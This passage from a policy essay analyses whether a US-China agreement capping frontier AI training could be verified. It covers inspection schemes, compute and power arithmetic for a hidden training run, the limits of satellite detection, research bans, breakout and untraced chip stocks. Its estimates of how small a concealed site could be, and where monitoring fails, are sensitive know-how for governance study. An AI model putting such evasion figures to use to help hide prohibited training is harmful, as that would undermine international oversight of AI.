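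A company could submit a harmless model for shared testing and then use a different one. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the tests in a protected part of the chip and later confirming that the same code and weights are in use. That would show that inspectors had tested the right model, but not that their tests were good enough to find its dangerous abilities.

Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most verification methods needed years of development. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all data entering and leaving a group of chips without a processor that both sides trust, but the method can't find undeclared chips. Amodo, a company working on verification, calls in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* for a team of testers who would try to defeat such systems and publish what they found, including failures.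 Until testers do this, claims that a method is secure against governments deserve caution.

Governments wouldn't have to wait for this technology if they accepted much more intrusive checks. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside the frontier companies. The inspectors could walk around the buildings and read messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but couldn't change anything. However, this would give each government's inspectors a close look at the other country's most valuable technology, and it would do little to find a project outside those companies.

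### Could a large training run be hidden?

Suppose the agreement banned training runs of 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100 might manage 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, about 40% of its top speed. The run would then take

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer could finish it in 100 days with some 29,000 chips.

Each H100 draws about 700 watts, so the chips alone would need 20 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates 10 megawatts for every 10,000 H100s, including servers and cooling, which brings the total to about 29 megawatts. That is roughly the average electricity use of 24,000 American homes.

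Satellites would probably find an undisguised data centre of this size, because it needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. A government that hid the site might succeed, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips. But it would also have to obtain the chips without leaving sales records and keep builders, technicians and researchers quiet.

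The site gets easier to hide as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an average threefold fall each year in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. The table shows how many H100s a developer would need for 100 days to get the same result:

| Size of run today | Chips today | Power today | Chips after one threefold gain | Chips after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 290 | 0.3 MW | 96 | 32 |
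| 10²⁵ operations | 2,900 | 3 MW | 960 | 320 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 29,000 | 29 MW | 9,600 | 3,200 |
| 10²⁷ operations | 290,000 | 290 MW | 96,000 | 32,000 |

After a year of average progress, the 10²⁶ run would need about 10 megawatts, near the limit of reliable satellite detection. After two years it would need about 3 megawatts, and its cooling equipment would be harder to tell from that of other buildings. More efficient chips would shrink the site further.

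The table also shows why choosing a threshold is difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals to ban training above a certain size, with limits ranging from MIRI's 10²⁴ operations to 10²⁷ in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*. A low limit leaves a wider margin of safety, but enforcing it would require inspectors to find just a few hundred chips. The six layers that Baker and colleagues describe are meant for work that takes thousands of chips several months, so most of them may not catch a run just above MIRI's limit.

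Companies seldom publish the size of their largest runs, so the comparison with 2026 is an estimate. Epoch AI put Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. It had earlier found that the largest runs were growing four- to fivefold a year. If that continued, the largest runs of mid-2026 took 2 to 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, which would require about 600,000 to 700,000 H100s running for 100 days. A site that big would be extremely hard to hide. The secret run in the example would use a twentieth to a twenty-fifth of that compute, but three years of threefold annual gains would more than make up the difference.

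### Rules on research

A cap on compute stays effective only while training methods improve slowly. MIRI's draft agreement would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips and on training spread across many small sites. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, could continue.

Restrictions on AI research would be harder to verify than a compute cap. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half the innovations behind two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from work on fewer than eight H100 chips. No known method could find every group of chips that small. Testing whether an idea still works in a large model takes far more chips, so that stage would be easier to detect.

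Scher lists 28 possible methods of checking or discouraging banned research. To find secret projects, he would rely mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence services. At known AI companies, software could review code for banned work and alert human inspectors only when it found something suspicious. Inspectors could also check whether a company's training runs used methods that didn't exist before the ban. That would stop a secret team from testing its ideas in a large, monitored data centre.

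An agreement would be easier to enforce because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people could push frontier AI forward. Most would probably obey a law that carried prison sentences. Scher guesses that frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its former level. But companies are trying to automate this research. Once AI can do most of it, a secret project will need chips and a capable model but hardly any people, so there will be fewer insiders to report it.

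An agreement could severely restrict freedom. Governments might use lists of researchers, monitoring of their computers and prepublication reviews to silence critics. In the United States, a ban on publishing research could also face a First Amendment challenge. Even for nuclear secrets, courts have never settled how far the government can restrict information that was developed privately.

### Would an agreement hold?

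The most obvious objection to an agreement is that either government could cheat. Verification doesn't need to catch every violation, only to make cheating risky enough that a government prefers to comply. Satellites, sales records, spies and informants might do this for training runs that need tens of thousands of chips. They are much less likely to catch a run that needs a few hundred, so the objection remains unanswered for very low compute thresholds and for limits on research.

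A country could also comply for years and then quickly restart, a move arms control specialists call breakout. If it had 100,000 H100s in a monitored data centre, it could expel the inspectors and complete the 10²⁶ run in 29 days. Gathering chips in known places makes them easier to disable, and Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let each country shut down the other's chips. But such a switch would attract hackers, and armed forces are unlikely to accept one in computers they depend on.

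Gan models how the danger of breakout grows during a pause. In the model, the lagging country starts six months behind and gets most of its progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stopped, the lagging country would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have less to copy as the gap narrowed. But if both countries kept adding chips during the pause, doubling their compute every six months, the lagging country could secretly restart and catch up faster. After a two-year pause, it would need less than six months.

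The leader then has less time to respond and must spend more on monitoring. In Gan's example, voluntary cooperation fails after about 19 months, when the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than either country gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to almost 32 months, while doubling it makes cooperation unworkable from the start. Plan A's pause is meant to last 60 months. These figures illustrate a mechanism, not forecasts, but they give a good reason to limit new chips during a pause, as MIRI's draft would allow. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* similarly warns that compute built up during a badly run pause could make later progress faster and more dangerous.

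The chips already in use are another problem. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators to trace much of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. If these were all H100s, they could carry out about 35 runs of the example's size at once, though they surely have many different owners. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would reach the largest sites on the first day and work down to groups of 100 chips by day 100.

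China would also have to declare its smuggled chips, which Scher and colleagues estimate at between 100,000 and a million H100s. It would be more likely to do so if Washington promised not to punish the owners. Existing chip stocks look manageable if the limit is high and both governments cooperate, but they are a much bigger problem if either government wants to keep a reserve.

Inspections could expose secrets that a government values more than the agreement, such as how a model works, where its defences are weak or what an intelligence agency uses it for. In commercial data centres, sealed devices and limits on connections between chips could eventually reduce this risk. MIRI's draft would let military sites use more automatic checks and admit fewer foreigners. But a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden project at those sites, and nobody has shown how to inspect them thoroughly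 without revealing military secrets.

The hardest political objection, as with the Baruch Plan, is that a freeze would lock in one side's lead, currently America's. Americans have the opposite worry about MIRI's draft, and MIRI accepts that it would give up the American lead over time. Washington could offer China supervised access to leading American models, and Baker and colleagues think inspectors could confirm that China was getting the models it had been promised.

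The two governments could also let China catch up before the freeze, as the Soviet Union had before the 1972 missile limits. That would be fairer to Beijing but harder to police. In Gan's model, a lagging country with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Inspections can't determine how large a lead either country should keep. Beijing also has a reason to wait because it expects its position to improve.
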